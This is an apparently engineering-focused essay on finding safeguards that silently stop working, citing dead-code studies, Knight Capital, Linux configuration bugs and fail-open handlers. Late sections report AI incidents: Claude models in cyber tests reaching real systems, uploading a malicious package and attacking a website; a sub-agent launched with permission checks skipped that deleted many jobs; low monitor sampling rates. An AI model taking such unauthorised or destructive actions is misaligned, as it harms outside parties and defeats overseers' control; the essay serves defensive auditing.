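A trace is therefore much better for proving a fault than for ruling one out. One refund without `issue_refund` in its chain of calls proves that a bypass exists, but a bypass may still exist even if a million traced refunds include the call, because the traces cover only the paths those refunds took.

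### How much code never runs

Several research groups have measured how much code in ordinary software nobody uses. None of the figures below come from AI products.

Eder and colleagues studied an eight-year-old C# web application that the reinsurer Munich Re used to predict damage. It had about 150 expert users in more than ten countries. For just over two years, they recorded which methods ran in production each day. To keep the system fast, their recorder attached a small hook to every method, removed it after the method's first call, and attached it again at the next restart. They followed each method across 19 versions of the program, even when developers renamed or moved it.

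Of 25,390 methods, 25 percent never ran, and these accounted for 7.6 percent of all modifications. The researchers discussed a random sample of 27 modified but unused methods with a developer and found that nine were unnecessary and four no longer existed. The 48 percent figure for unnecessary changes is based on these 13 cases.

One of the unused methods the researchers found was supposed to validate a set of data. Because nothing ran it, users could put inconsistent records into the database. The researchers were looking for wasted maintenance work, but this method was also a vestigial safeguard. It shows that such checks turn up in real business software, though one anecdote from a small sample doesn't show how common they are.

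For the 25 percent figure, Eder and colleagues counted a method as "unused" if it did not run during the study, and they say the unused code includes exception handlers. Romano and colleagues and the JavaScript paper both cite the figure as the share of methods that were dead. The difference is large for safeguards, because a working error handler that had no errors to handle for two years would count as unused.

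Romano and colleagues measured something closer to dead code in the strict sense. They used a static tool to find methods in Java desktop applications that were unreachable from the program's entry points. Of 35 applications, 32 contained dead methods. The median share of methods that were dead was 11.95 percent, and the mean was 15.94 percent. The sample is narrow because the researchers kept only the 35 of 2,484 candidate projects that they could compile.

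Of the 13 applications that could be followed through more than one version, three never had any dead methods, five had a constant number, and in five the number went up and down. One application went from zero dead methods to 60 and back within a single version. An annual audit would probably miss a change like that, but a check at every build would catch it.

The interviews in the same study suggest several ways code becomes dead. Some developers write code that nothing calls yet because they expect to need it later. Others inherit dead code from another company. Some make code dead without noticing, for example by editing the only method that calls it, as the shop's engineer did when writing the executor. *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?* (Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues, 2019) lists a related cause, in which somebody reimplements a function and leaves the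 original in place. The paper's static analysis tool looked for unnecessary code that ordinary dead-code detectors miss, and developers agreed with 34 percent of its recommendations. At that rate, a tool's report justifies inspecting a safeguard but is far from enough to justify deleting it.

*On the spread and evolution of dead methods in Java desktop applications* (Caivano, 2023) examined 1,587 commits from 23 open-source projects. Most dead methods were "stillborn", meaning that they never had a caller. Dead methods tended to stay in the code for a long time, and developers rarely revived them. The tool used to detect them had an average precision of 84 percent in an earlier evaluation, so about one in six of the methods it flagged was not actually dead.

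If safeguards follow the same pattern, most dead ones never had a caller, so searching a project's history for the moment when a check lost its caller would miss them. But the share that never had a caller is probably lower for safeguards. The professionals whom Romano and colleagues interviewed said that they routinely write small methods for reading and setting values without worrying about whether anything will use them, and few people write a fraud check that way.

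Dead code also makes a program harder to understand. Romano and colleagues ran four experiments in which 83 students worked on a program either with or without dead code. In the three experiments on comprehension, students given dead code took about as long as the others but understood less, scoring 0.41 on average against 0.61. The effect on modifying code was less clear. Dead code made no significant difference among 47 students who already knew the program, and the experiment on unfamiliar code had only six participants.

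But some of the 47 students edited dead code, apparently without realising it. This happened 14 times, and in ten of those cases the student's solution was wrong. Suppose the finance team asks for the refund limit to drop from $200 to $100. An engineer changes the number in `check_refund`, sees the tests pass and tells finance that the new limit is in force, although there is still no limit in the chat window.

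In the JavaScript paper, removing dead code from 30 mobile web applications made them load faster and send less data, with no significant effect on energy use. These results give teams a reason to remove dead code but little information about safeguards.

Nobody appears to have repeated these prevalence studies in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Unsafe and Unused?* (2026), examines how often other code calls the methods in utility files of mature open-source projects, and whether those files are more likely than others to need security fixes. Both questions are relevant to safeguards because programmers often put validation functions in utility files.

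These rates do show that code without callers is common in working software, so an auditor shouldn't be surprised to find a safeguard among it. But a general dead-code report is a poor place to start. At the median rate of 12 percent, a product with 5,000 methods would have about 600 dead ones, and the auditor would have to pick out the few that were meant to protect something. The auditor can avoid that sorting by starting from the register.

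The rates don't measure what share of safeguards are vestigial, and could overestimate or underestimate it. They may be too high because they include unused convenience methods and code for future features. But they leave out checks that are called on only some of the paths, like the one in the half-migrated shop, and checks whose setting is missing or whose service has been retired, which would make them too low.

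### Old code that runs again

A broken safeguard does no harm as long as the code containing it stays unused. On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because unused code with a broken safeguard came back into use. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight's order router filled large "parent" orders by sending smaller "child" orders to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where other code could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code to use it in another application. Power Peg no longer had a working limit after the move, and nobody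 retested it.

Seven years later, Knight wrote new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked. When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not send that information to the router.

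Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the incident, engineers tried removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused Power Peg to start on those as well. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

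A dominance search in 2005 might have found the fault, depending on where the counter was moved, but the SEC's order doesn't give enough detail to tell. If Power Peg no longer passed through the counter, the search would have found a path to the market without a limit. If the counter was still on the path but ran too early to see the completed trades, the search would have found nothing wrong. A test would have caught the fault in either case, and the SEC concluded that retesting in 2005 could have revealed the problem.

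A graph of the new source code in July 2012 would not have helped, because Power Peg was supposed to be gone from it. The danger was only on the server that the technician missed, so step 2 uses the code that production is running.

Knight had also reviewed its controls the year before, but according to the SEC, the company mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, and in later reviews it did not consider unused code on the servers. An inventory that started from the protected action, sending an order to the market, would at least have led Knight to ask what limited the router's output.

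Outdated instructions to a language model can return in a similar way. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the AI company xAI's explanation of why its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Late on July 7, 2025, an update to code upstream of the chatbot restored deprecated instructions, including ones to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. xAI found that these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances and reinforce extremist views that users had already expressed. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the deprecated code and refactored the system.

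xAI's account doesn't mention a check that stopped working, so this is a case of old text returning and not of a lost safeguard. It does expose a gap in the procedure. Instructions to a model usually sit in text files or strings, and a graph of function calls leaves them out. The same is true of an instruction that acts as a safeguard, such as "never refund more than $200". To cover both, the graph needs a node for each block of instructions, with an arrow from the code that loads it. The auditor can then list the old instructions that production can still load, and the entry points whose prompts lack the ones they need.

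## Finding safeguards that depend on something removed

A call graph can show that every refund passes through `check_refund` even though the fraud check inside it blocks nobody. The check still calls a fraud-score service that another team has retired. To find a fault like this, an auditor has to list what each safeguard depends on and confirm that each dependency still exists.

### How a missing service becomes an approved refund

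Suppose that after the old service is retired, a customer it would have scored 0.95 asks for a $150 refund. The call to the service fails with a `ServiceError`, as it would on a time-out, and the catch-all handler sets `score = 0`. The function then returns ALLOW, and `issue_refund` pays the customer.

The handler replaces the error with a number that looks like an excellent fraud score, so later code cannot distinguish a trusted customer from one nobody checked.

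Some removals don't raise an error. Suppose the service still runs, but its owners rename the `score` field in its replies to `risk`. If the shop's client reads the field with `reply.get("score", 0)`, which returns zero when the field is absent, every customer gets a score of zero and the client logs no error.

| What is missing | What the program gets | How the check stops blocking |
|---|---|---|
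| A retired service or classifier model | An error on every call | A handler supplies a harmless-looking score |
| A renamed field | No value | A default fills the gap |
| A deleted framework class | An import error at start-up | A handler sets the filter to "none" and later code skips it |
| A component that nobody installed | Often nothing | The rule exists but nothing enforces it |

The agent toolkit LangChain provides an example of the third row. Version 1.0, released in October 2025, moved older components to a separate package called langchain-classic, including one that sends text to OpenAI's moderation service. After the upgrade, a program that imports this component from its old location crashes at start-up, so programmers notice the problem and fix it quickly. But if a programmer has wrapped the import in an error handler so that the product can run without moderation, the product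 starts normally after the upgrade with moderation turned off.

A large removal of the first kind is due within weeks. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives a comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help with migration. A forum that wraps its call in a handler like the shop's will give every comment a score of zero once the service shuts down. Researchers depend on the service too, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for fields that include the evaluation of language models. An evaluation script with the same default would report zero toxicity for a model whose output was never scored.

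### Rules with nothing to enforce them

Kubernetes, a system for running programs on a cluster of servers, lets a team write network policies that restrict which programs can connect to each other. A team could use one to stop an agent's sandbox from reaching the payment system directly. Kubernetes relies on a network plugin to enforce these policies, and not every plugin supports them. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, creating a policy without a controller that implements it "will have no effect". If a team moves to a cluster whose plugin doesn't support network policies, it can load the same policy files, but they won't restrict the sandbox's connections.

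Kubernetes (2021) reported that its test suite had always included tests of network policies, but that for a time its automated testing didn't run them. The developers then built a tool that shows which programs in a standard set can connect to each other under a given policy. The tool exposed a bug in one of the network plugins.

Kubernetes also had a built-in control called PodSecurityPolicy, which refused to start programs that asked for dangerous privileges, such as full access to the host machine. The developers deprecated it in version 1.21 (April 2021) and removed it in version 1.25 (August 2022). A team that upgraded without setting up the replacement lost this protection, even though the policy files were still in its repository. Loading the files again would produce an error, but a team whose cluster is already running has little reason to do so.

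The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar fault. The plane has two sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and an alert called AOA Disagree that tells the pilots when the sensors disagree. Boeing intended the alert to be standard, but in May 2019 it disclosed that the display software activated the alert only on planes with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Boeing's engineers had discovered this in 2017, and the company put off the fix to a later software update because its review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety. A test on a plane with every option would have found nothing wrong, so product teams should test each safeguard on the smallest configuration they sell.

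### A commit guard with an empty list

*When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026), an engineer's account, traces the failure of a safeguard on a personal computer through each layer. The guard scanned every commit, or saved set of code changes, for passwords and confidential names. It was a shell script that got its list of search patterns from a Python helper, which needed a package called PyYAML.

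The computer had three copies of Python. The one the engineer normally used had the package, but a session with a different search order could pick a copy without it. The helper then crashed and printed no patterns. The script ran the helper like this:

```
eval "$(python3 helper.py)"
```

The shell runs the helper and executes its output as commands. Here the output was empty, and executing nothing counts as success. So the script had an empty list of patterns, found no matches and let the commit through. An error message appeared on the screen, but nobody saw it at the time. The engineer learned how long the guard had been weak only from a later audit.

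The repaired script checks whether the helper reported failure, requires the helper's output to end with a marker showing that it finished, and refuses to run with an empty pattern list. The engineer also rewrote the helper so that it no longer needs the package.

A later step could still fail unnoticed. It removed permitted matches with the search tool `grep`, which normally returns 1 if it selects no lines and 2 if an error occurs. The script ended this step with `|| true`, which turns both into success. An invalid pattern in the list of exceptions would make `grep` fail and print nothing, so every match would be lost, including real passwords.

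Both faults have the same cause as the shop's zero. The guard returned an empty result both when it checked and found nothing and when it could not check. A safeguard needs at least three results: clean, violation and unable to check. According to the account, nearly every homemade script of this kind that the engineer had inspected had some version of the problem. That is one person's experience, but the problem would spread easily through copied snippets.

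### Linux code that waits for options nobody can choose

The closest direct measurements of code that refers to missing things come from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Kconfig files, which are separate from the code, define thousands of options that people choose from when they build the kernel. Programmers mark blocks of code with `#ifdef` and an option's name, and the compiler includes a block only if its option is on. If a block names an option that Kconfig doesn't define, nobody can turn the option on, so the compiler always leaves the block out, without a warning.

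Tartler, Lohmann and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Consistency in Compile-Time–Configurable System Software*, compared the two sets of files automatically. They found 1,776 defects: 1,316 mismatched names and 460 contradictory conditions. The code had 85,291 such blocks, or about 65 for every mismatched name. Most of the defects seem to have done little harm. The researchers sent the kernel's developers patches for 364 of them. The developers confirmed 147, and 20 turned out to be new bugs.

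One of the real bugs came from writing `CPU_HOTPLUG` instead of the option's actual name, `HOTPLUG_CPU`. The mistake removed a block that released memory after a processor went offline. Sincero, Tartler and colleagues report in *Facing the Linux 8000 Feature Nightmare* that it went undetected for six months. The code looked correct to anyone who read it, and users who selected the real option still didn't get the missing block.

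In *Linux Variability Anomalies* (2013), Nadi, Dietrich and colleagues examined how such references arose in ten kernel releases over almost 21 months. The number of blocks with missing options fell from 706 to 420 in that time. On average, they could trace 14 percent of the cases in a release to an incomplete change, in which somebody removed or renamed an option in Kconfig but left the old name in the code. Their matching method was deliberately cautious, so the true share may be higher. A quick look at the untraced cases suggested that many of those blocks had never worked.

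Rothberg (2014), in *Years of Variability Bugs in Linux*, studied 277 cases by hand, from 24 kernel versions.

| How the code came to name a missing option | Cases |
|---|---|
| Somebody changed the name in existing code to one that Kconfig lacked | 133 |
| Somebody added a new file or block that named a missing option | 91 |
| Somebody removed or renamed the option in Kconfig | 33 |
| Developers excluded the code on purpose | 16 |
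| Somebody added an option that itself depended on a missing one | 4 |

Removal and renaming therefore explain only 12 percent of Rothberg's cases. A single patch to the code for one family of processors introduced 119 faulty references, which probably make up most of the first row. Without them the share would still be only about 21 percent. Most of the references were wrong from the start, much as most dead methods in Caivano's Java projects never had a caller. An audit that looks only at what a company has retired would therefore miss many faulty references. For safeguards the share due to removal is probably higher, because an engineer who tries a new fraud check even once will notice if the service's name is wrong.

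The faults also last for an average of six releases, or about ten months, according to Nadi and colleagues. Rothberg's average was 3.65 releases, but he could follow only defects that appeared and disappeared within his 24 versions. Only 923 of the 4,727 defects of all kinds that he identified did so. Nadi and colleagues counted a defect still present at the end of their study as lasting one release, so both averages are probably too low.

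Of 106 patches that Nadi and colleagues reviewed, 95 removed dead code, but removal was sometimes the wrong fix. In nine cases where a patch proposed removal, the kernel's developers wanted to keep the code and attach it to an option that did exist. They still needed what the code did but had lost the option that enabled it, just as the shop still needs a fraud check after losing the service.

These figures come from one operating system, and few of the blocks were safeguards. They show that programmers leave broken references in carefully reviewed code for months, but not how often they do so in AI products.

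### What error handlers did in 48 serious failures

A missing dependency usually causes an error, so the outcome depends on the code that handles the error. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. They called 48 catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

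In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had signalled an error that need not have been fatal, and then handled it wrongly. Among the other failures, the figure was 25 percent. The catastrophic failures break down as follows:

- In 25 percent, the handler ignored the error or only wrote it to a log.
- In 8 percent, the handler caught too many kinds of error and shut everything down.
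- In 2 percent, the handler contained a note such as "TODO".
- In 23 percent, the handler was specific to the system but so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault.
- In 34 percent, the handler failed in a complex situation that its programmers had not foreseen.

The developers had nearly always expected that an error could occur and had written a handler for it, but were, in the paper's words, "simply sloppy". One handler in the database HBase contained only the comment "Will never happen", although a large enough number could trigger the error.

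Developers had logged all but one of the ignored errors, but this didn't prevent the failures. Reproducing a failure generated a median of 824 log messages, so the useful one was easy to miss. Adding a log line to the shop's handler would probably achieve little unless it also alerted somebody.

The 92 percent doesn't measure the chance that a given handler is faulty, because Yuan and colleagues started from failures and did not see the errors that handlers dealt with correctly. Those failures were outages and lost data, where something visibly breaks. A fraud check that approves everyone would probably not appear in their sample, because no user would report it.

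### Whether to fail open or fail closed

The amount of money the shop loses from `score = 0` depends on how long the service is gone. Assume the shop handles 200 refunds a day, averaging $80 each, and the fraud check normally blocks two of them.

| | Service down ten minutes a month | Service retired, and nobody notices for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | About $1 a month in bad refunds | $58,400 in bad refunds |
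| Fail closed | One or two refunds delayed each month | All refunds stop, so somebody notices within hours |

After the service is retired, failing open costs the shop $160 a day, and more if fraudsters notice, but the program can't distinguish a retirement from a short outage. The shop could limit the loss by letting the check fail open for at most an hour, then blocking refunds until the service responds. At that rate, a retirement would cost about $7 before refunds stopped.

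The content filter in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted model service, is designed to fail open. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the response contains an error in place of the filter's results. This design is defensible for a provider with many customers, because most requests are harmless and failing closed would turn a filter outage into an outage of every product built on the service. But it leaves part of the safeguard to the customer. A product can check for the error and, during an outage, withhold answers on dangerous subjects while still answering questions about recipes. Without that check, the product fails open whether or not its developers intended it to.

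Failing closed can also do damage if the handler stops too much. Yuan and colleagues describe a storage system in which each server was supposed to shut down if its software version was incompatible. The handler caught every kind of error, so a brief glitch in the central server shut down every storage server in the cluster. A safeguard that fails closed should block the action it guards and leave the rest of the product running, so that the agent can still look up orders when the fraud service is down.

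If a guard often blocks legitimate work, people may start to bypass it. The commit guard's author therefore treats the false alarm rate as a security property and gives legitimate work a narrow, recorded exception.

These arguments suggest choosing by how much harm the action could do and whether anyone can undo it:

| If the action goes ahead wrongly | When the safeguard can't run |
|---|---|
| The harm is small and easy to undo, such as a wrong label on a support ticket | Proceed, record it, and start blocking after a fixed time |
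| The harm is moderate or hard to undo, such as a $150 refund | Hold the action for a person to decide |
| The harm is severe or permanent, such as a wiped database or instructions for a weapon | Block |

If it's unclear which row an action belongs in, the stricter row is the better guess, because people report wrong blocks but often not wrong approvals. The table doesn't work when refusing is itself dangerous, such as when an agent relays calls for medical help. Such an action needs a second safeguard or a person on standby. An alert like Boeing's has no action to block, so the equivalent of failing closed is a visible notice that the alert is unavailable.

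### Four ways to find a missing dependency

**The build should check that every reference resolves.** Sincero and colleagues state that every option the Linux code refers to must have a definition. For an agent product, the same rule should cover service addresses, model names, fields in replies, framework classes and policy types. Linux has for years had a script that checks its options. Rothberg rewrote it to search build files and Kconfig as well as source code, and it can check whether a single commit introduces an undefined name. According to its history log, a newer checker by Andrew Jones reports new undefined names as errors unless they are on a written list of exclusions. That design suits safeguards because a team can adopt it without first fixing every old fault.

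The search has to include indirect dependencies. In one of Rothberg's cases, code for the Microblaze processor used an option to choose between a configured memory address and a fallback. The option existed, but it depended on another option that did not exist for Microblaze, so the kernel always used the fallback. A build check also covers only the build machine, and other environments may differ. The commit guard's package, for example, was installed in one copy of Python but not in another. The program should therefore repeat the check when it starts in production.

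Vendors often publish retirement notices with dates. Google Cloud, for example, lists its Vertex Explainable AI feature as deprecated on March 16, 2026, with a shutdown on March 16, 2027. A scheduled job can compare these notices with the dependency field of the safeguard register and open a task for the safeguard's owner when it finds a match. Such a job would have given months of warning before Perspective API's retirement.

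Another team in the same company ran the shop's fraud service, so there was no public notice of its retirement. That team should search the register before retiring a service and check the service's access logs for remaining callers. The logs need to cover a long period, since a safeguard on a rare action may call the service only a few times a year.

**Teams can ban handlers that treat an error as permission.** Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator, a checker that looks for handlers that are empty or only log, contain "TODO" or "FIXME", or catch a broad class of errors and then shut the program down. On nine systems, it found 500 bugs and bad practices, with 115 false alarms, and took less than 15 seconds per system. The researchers reported 171 of the findings, and developers confirmed or fixed 143. Aspirator would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems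 the researchers had studied.

Aspirator would miss the shop's fault, however, because a handler that contains `score = 0` is neither empty nor a log line. Safeguards need a stricter rule, under which no handler inside one may supply a value that can lead to ALLOW. The fraud check could then look like this:

```
    try:
        score = fraud_service.score(order.customer)
    except ServiceError:
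        return HOLD
```

`issue_refund` pays only if the result is ALLOW, so HOLD stops the payment, and the shop can refer the refund to a person for review. The client should also read the score with `reply["score"]`, which raises an error if the field is missing, and `check_refund` should let that error stop the refund. The register should list any exception to the rule, such as an hour of failing open, and who agreed to it.

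**Removing each dependency in staging tests the safeguard's behaviour directly.** Staging is a copy of the product that serves no real customers. The first three methods, by contrast, depend on someone having listed the dependency or on a tool recognising the pattern. The drill seldom needs elaborate equipment. Yuan and colleagues judged that a unit test could reproduce 77 percent of the failures they studied, even though most had occurred on large clusters.

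The drill needs a refund of about $50 from a test customer whom the service scores above 0.8, and an ordinary customer for comparison. A $340 refund would not test the fraud check, because a working $200 limit would block it whatever the check did.

| State of the fraud service | Suspicious customer, $50 | Ordinary customer, $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Blocked, reason "fraud score" | Paid |
| Switched off | Held, reason "fraud check unavailable" | Held, same reason |
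| Replies without the `score` field | Held, reason "fraud check unavailable" | Held, same reason |

In the second row, both customers would get their refunds with the original handler. The reasons matter because an unrelated fault, such as a broken connection to the payment provider, can also stop a refund and make the drill appear to succeed. The shop should also test with a service that accepts the connection but never answers, since a program may handle a slow reply differently from a refused connection.

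A company can run the same drill before it retires something. If the team that owned the fraud service had switched it off in staging for a day and requested refunds as a suspicious test customer, the team would have found that the refund check depended on the service while they could still turn it back on.

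## Finding safeguards switched off by a setting

`check_refund` can run on every code path to the payment, and the fraud service it calls can be working, yet it can still allow a $5,000 refund because nobody set `REFUND_LIMIT` in production. A call graph or dependency check won't show this. The auditor needs the values that the running program uses, which can differ between servers and kinds of traffic.

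### Anthropic's feedback platforms

The best-documented AI case is the eleven-month gap mentioned in the opening section, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed in August. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its models to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. It also has people outside the company talk to the models and rate their answers on what it calls human feedback platforms. The classifiers did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

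According to The Next Web, about 50,000 workers had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Most of these workers could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted them, and many vendors had no screening that could keep out the kind of person the classifiers are meant to stop.

The internal-use flag that caused the gap turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer.

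The classifiers had never run on this route, so nobody could have found the fault by looking for a change that broke them. Comparing the number of exchanges with the number of classifier verdicts would have exposed it on the first day. The two counts should match when a classifier runs on all traffic, but the platforms handled an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day and the classifiers produced no verdicts.

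In its previous risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low" instead of "very low". A register that started from the protected action would have had to list the platforms, because model output reaches people there.

To find out what the gap had let through, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 examine every human message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

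- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers.
- 62 came from everybody else.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had possible harmful uses as well as legitimate ones. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, explains that meaningful help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks.

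The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that somebody might be stuck on only one or two problems, and that a single conversation could solve them. The scan is reassuring whichever view is right, though it could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised as harmful.

Anthropic concluded from the discovery that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, because the fault went unnoticed for eleven months despite reviews, dashboards and the chance that someone would spot it, and the company would rely on the same means to notice another.

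### Evaluations connected to the internet by mistake

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment. This prompted Anthropic to examine its own evaluations, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment that an outside partner had built and mistakenly left with internet access.

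In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Casar, a member of the US Congress, put the number of runs in the company's review at 141,006 and asked whether the three incidents were the only ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*, the company went on to scan about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and in August found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The same partner had built the evaluations in all four incidents.

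One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards on purpose, since the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. That left the environment's configuration as more or less the only layer of defence, as Anthropic acknowledges. The decision to run without safeguards was sound only while the network was closed, but nothing connected the two settings. (An incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 looks similar, but there the institute had given the model internet access deliberately.)

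The instructions to the models made the problem worse. They told Claude that it had no internet access, so when it found evidence of real systems, it had a reason to think they were simulated. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording remains a correct instruction even when a change to the network setting makes the old one false.

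Anthropic also asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Internally, it is building the controls mentioned in the opening section, which are meant to prevent agents from being run accidentally with weaker mitigations. ai.rud.is recounts another incident that shows why Anthropic needs them. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and legacy instructions caused the agent to start several sub-agents with an option that skips permission checks. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's usage nor the sub-agents. Anthropic learned of the problem only when one sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs.

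Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Blocking controls now exist that would very likely have prevented the bypass. The main agent's configuration could have been correct, because the sub-agents got theirs from a line in some old instructions. Each process that an agent starts has its own effective configuration, so an auditor has to check those as well as the main agent's.

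### How a safety value gets lost

Programs usually assemble their settings in layers. Defaults in the code come first, then a general settings file, then a file for the specific environment, then environment variables, and finally command-line options. Each layer replaces values from earlier layers. A feature-flag service may also change some settings while the program runs.

Suppose the shop moves its refund limit into this kind of system:

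```
refunds.yaml          limit: 200
production.yaml       limit:               # to be filled in
server environment    REFUND_LIMT=200      # misspelt
```

The first file sets a sensible limit. The second leaves it blank, which YAML (the format of these files) treats as null, or "no value". Many programs that merge settings let a null replace an earlier value, so the 200 is lost. The environment variable would have restored it, but its name is misspelt and the program reads only `REFUND_LIMIT`. Production therefore runs without a limit, although an auditor will still find `limit: 200` in the repository and another 200 on the server.

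The program's own code can turn a legal value into no limit at all. The shop's condition now reads `if limit and amount > limit`, and Python treats both null and zero as false:

| Line in the file | Value the program gets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `limit: 200` | 200 | Blocks refunds above $200 |
| `limit:` | Null | No limit |
| `limt: 200` | Null | No limit |
| `limit: 20000`, meant as cents | 20000 | Blocks refunds above $20,000 |
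| `limit: 0` | 0 | No limit |

The last row is the worst. An engineer might set the limit to zero to stop all refunds during a wave of fraud, but this would remove the limit instead. The earlier version of the code didn't have this fault because it read the limit from an environment variable. Environment variables are text, and Python treats the text "0" as true. Moving the setting from a variable to a file therefore reverses the meaning of zero, even though the change looks like pure tidying.

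A value can also be valid but too small to matter. Anthropic's offline monitors read only a sample of some kinds of internal traffic. The blog ai.rud.is lists the sampling rates, which include 25 percent for impactful tool calls from common coding agents but 0.2 percent for other internal traffic that involves tools. If each call has an independent 0.2 percent chance of review, the chance that a monitor reads any of 50 calls in a run is only about 10 percent. According to the blog, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating happened on traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. Such a monitor is still running, but a register entry that records only "monitoring: on" would be misleading.

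If a product leaves a safety setting out of its requests to a model provider, the provider chooses the value. Google's Gemini API lets developers set a blocking threshold for each of several categories, including harassment and dangerous content. For the first Gemini 1.5 models, omitting the threshold meant that Google blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm. By late 2025, Google's documentation listed the default as off for the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. These models have their own safety training, and Google always blocks certain content, such as material that endangers children. But a team that relied on the old default lost a filter by changing the model's name in one line, with no error and no edit to any safety code. A team can avoid this by sending the threshold it wants with each request, whatever the newest model's default is.

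**Assertions.** Python programmers often write a quick check like this:

```
assert amount <= limit, "refund too large"
```

In normal use, the line stops the refund with an error. But Python's optimisation option, `-O`, removes every assertion, and setting the environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` does the same. Somebody who turns it on to save a little memory also removes the refund limit, and the tests still pass if they run without the option. Python's designers meant assertions for catching programming mistakes during development, so a safeguard needs an ordinary `if` statement instead. Searching for `assert` in the files listed in the register will find the assertions to rewrite.

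**Observe-only modes.** When a trial run never leads to enforcement, the safeguard is often running in a built-in mode that records detections without acting on them. This mode lets the team find false alarms before they annoy anyone, but it has no natural end. Turning on enforcement might break something, so the team always has a small reason to put it off. Meanwhile, the dashboard fills with detections, as it would if the safeguard were working.

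### How often settings go wrong

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations, 309 from a commercial storage system with thousands of customers and 237 from four open-source systems, including the MySQL database and the Apache web server. Wrong parameter values caused 70.0 to 85.5 percent of the misconfigurations, depending on the system. Most of the others involved incompatible or wrongly assembled components.

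Between 38.1 and 53.7 percent of the wrong values broke a format or content rule, so an automatic checker could have rejected them. The rest, roughly half, were legal values that were still wrong. A blank refund limit is in this second group if the program accepts blanks. In the same study, 21.7 to 57.3 percent of the misconfigurations involved settings outside the system under study, some of them on other machines. An audit that reads only the product's own repository would miss those settings.

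Like the failures Yuan and colleagues studied, these cases all came from problems that somebody had noticed, so they don't show how likely any particular setting is to be wrong.

The timing of a check matters as much as its strictness. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied settings that control how widely used server programs handle failures. Programs don't need these settings to start, so they often first read them during a failure. Depending on the program, 14.0 to 93.2 percent of these settings had no code to check them at start-up.

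The repaired fraud check has this weakness. It returns HOLD when the fraud service is down, and the shop then sends the refund to a review queue. If somebody misspells the queue's name in the settings, everything works until the first outage, when the shop can't deliver the held refunds to the queue.

Xu and colleagues built a tool called PCHECK, which reads a program's source code and generates checks that run at start-up. Each check imitates what the program would later do with a setting's value, without the side effects, and reports any error. PCHECK caught more than 75 percent of the real latent errors they tested it on, and 37 of the errors it found were new. A small team can write similar checks by hand for a few settings. For example, the shop's agent can look up the review queue when it starts to confirm that the queue exists.

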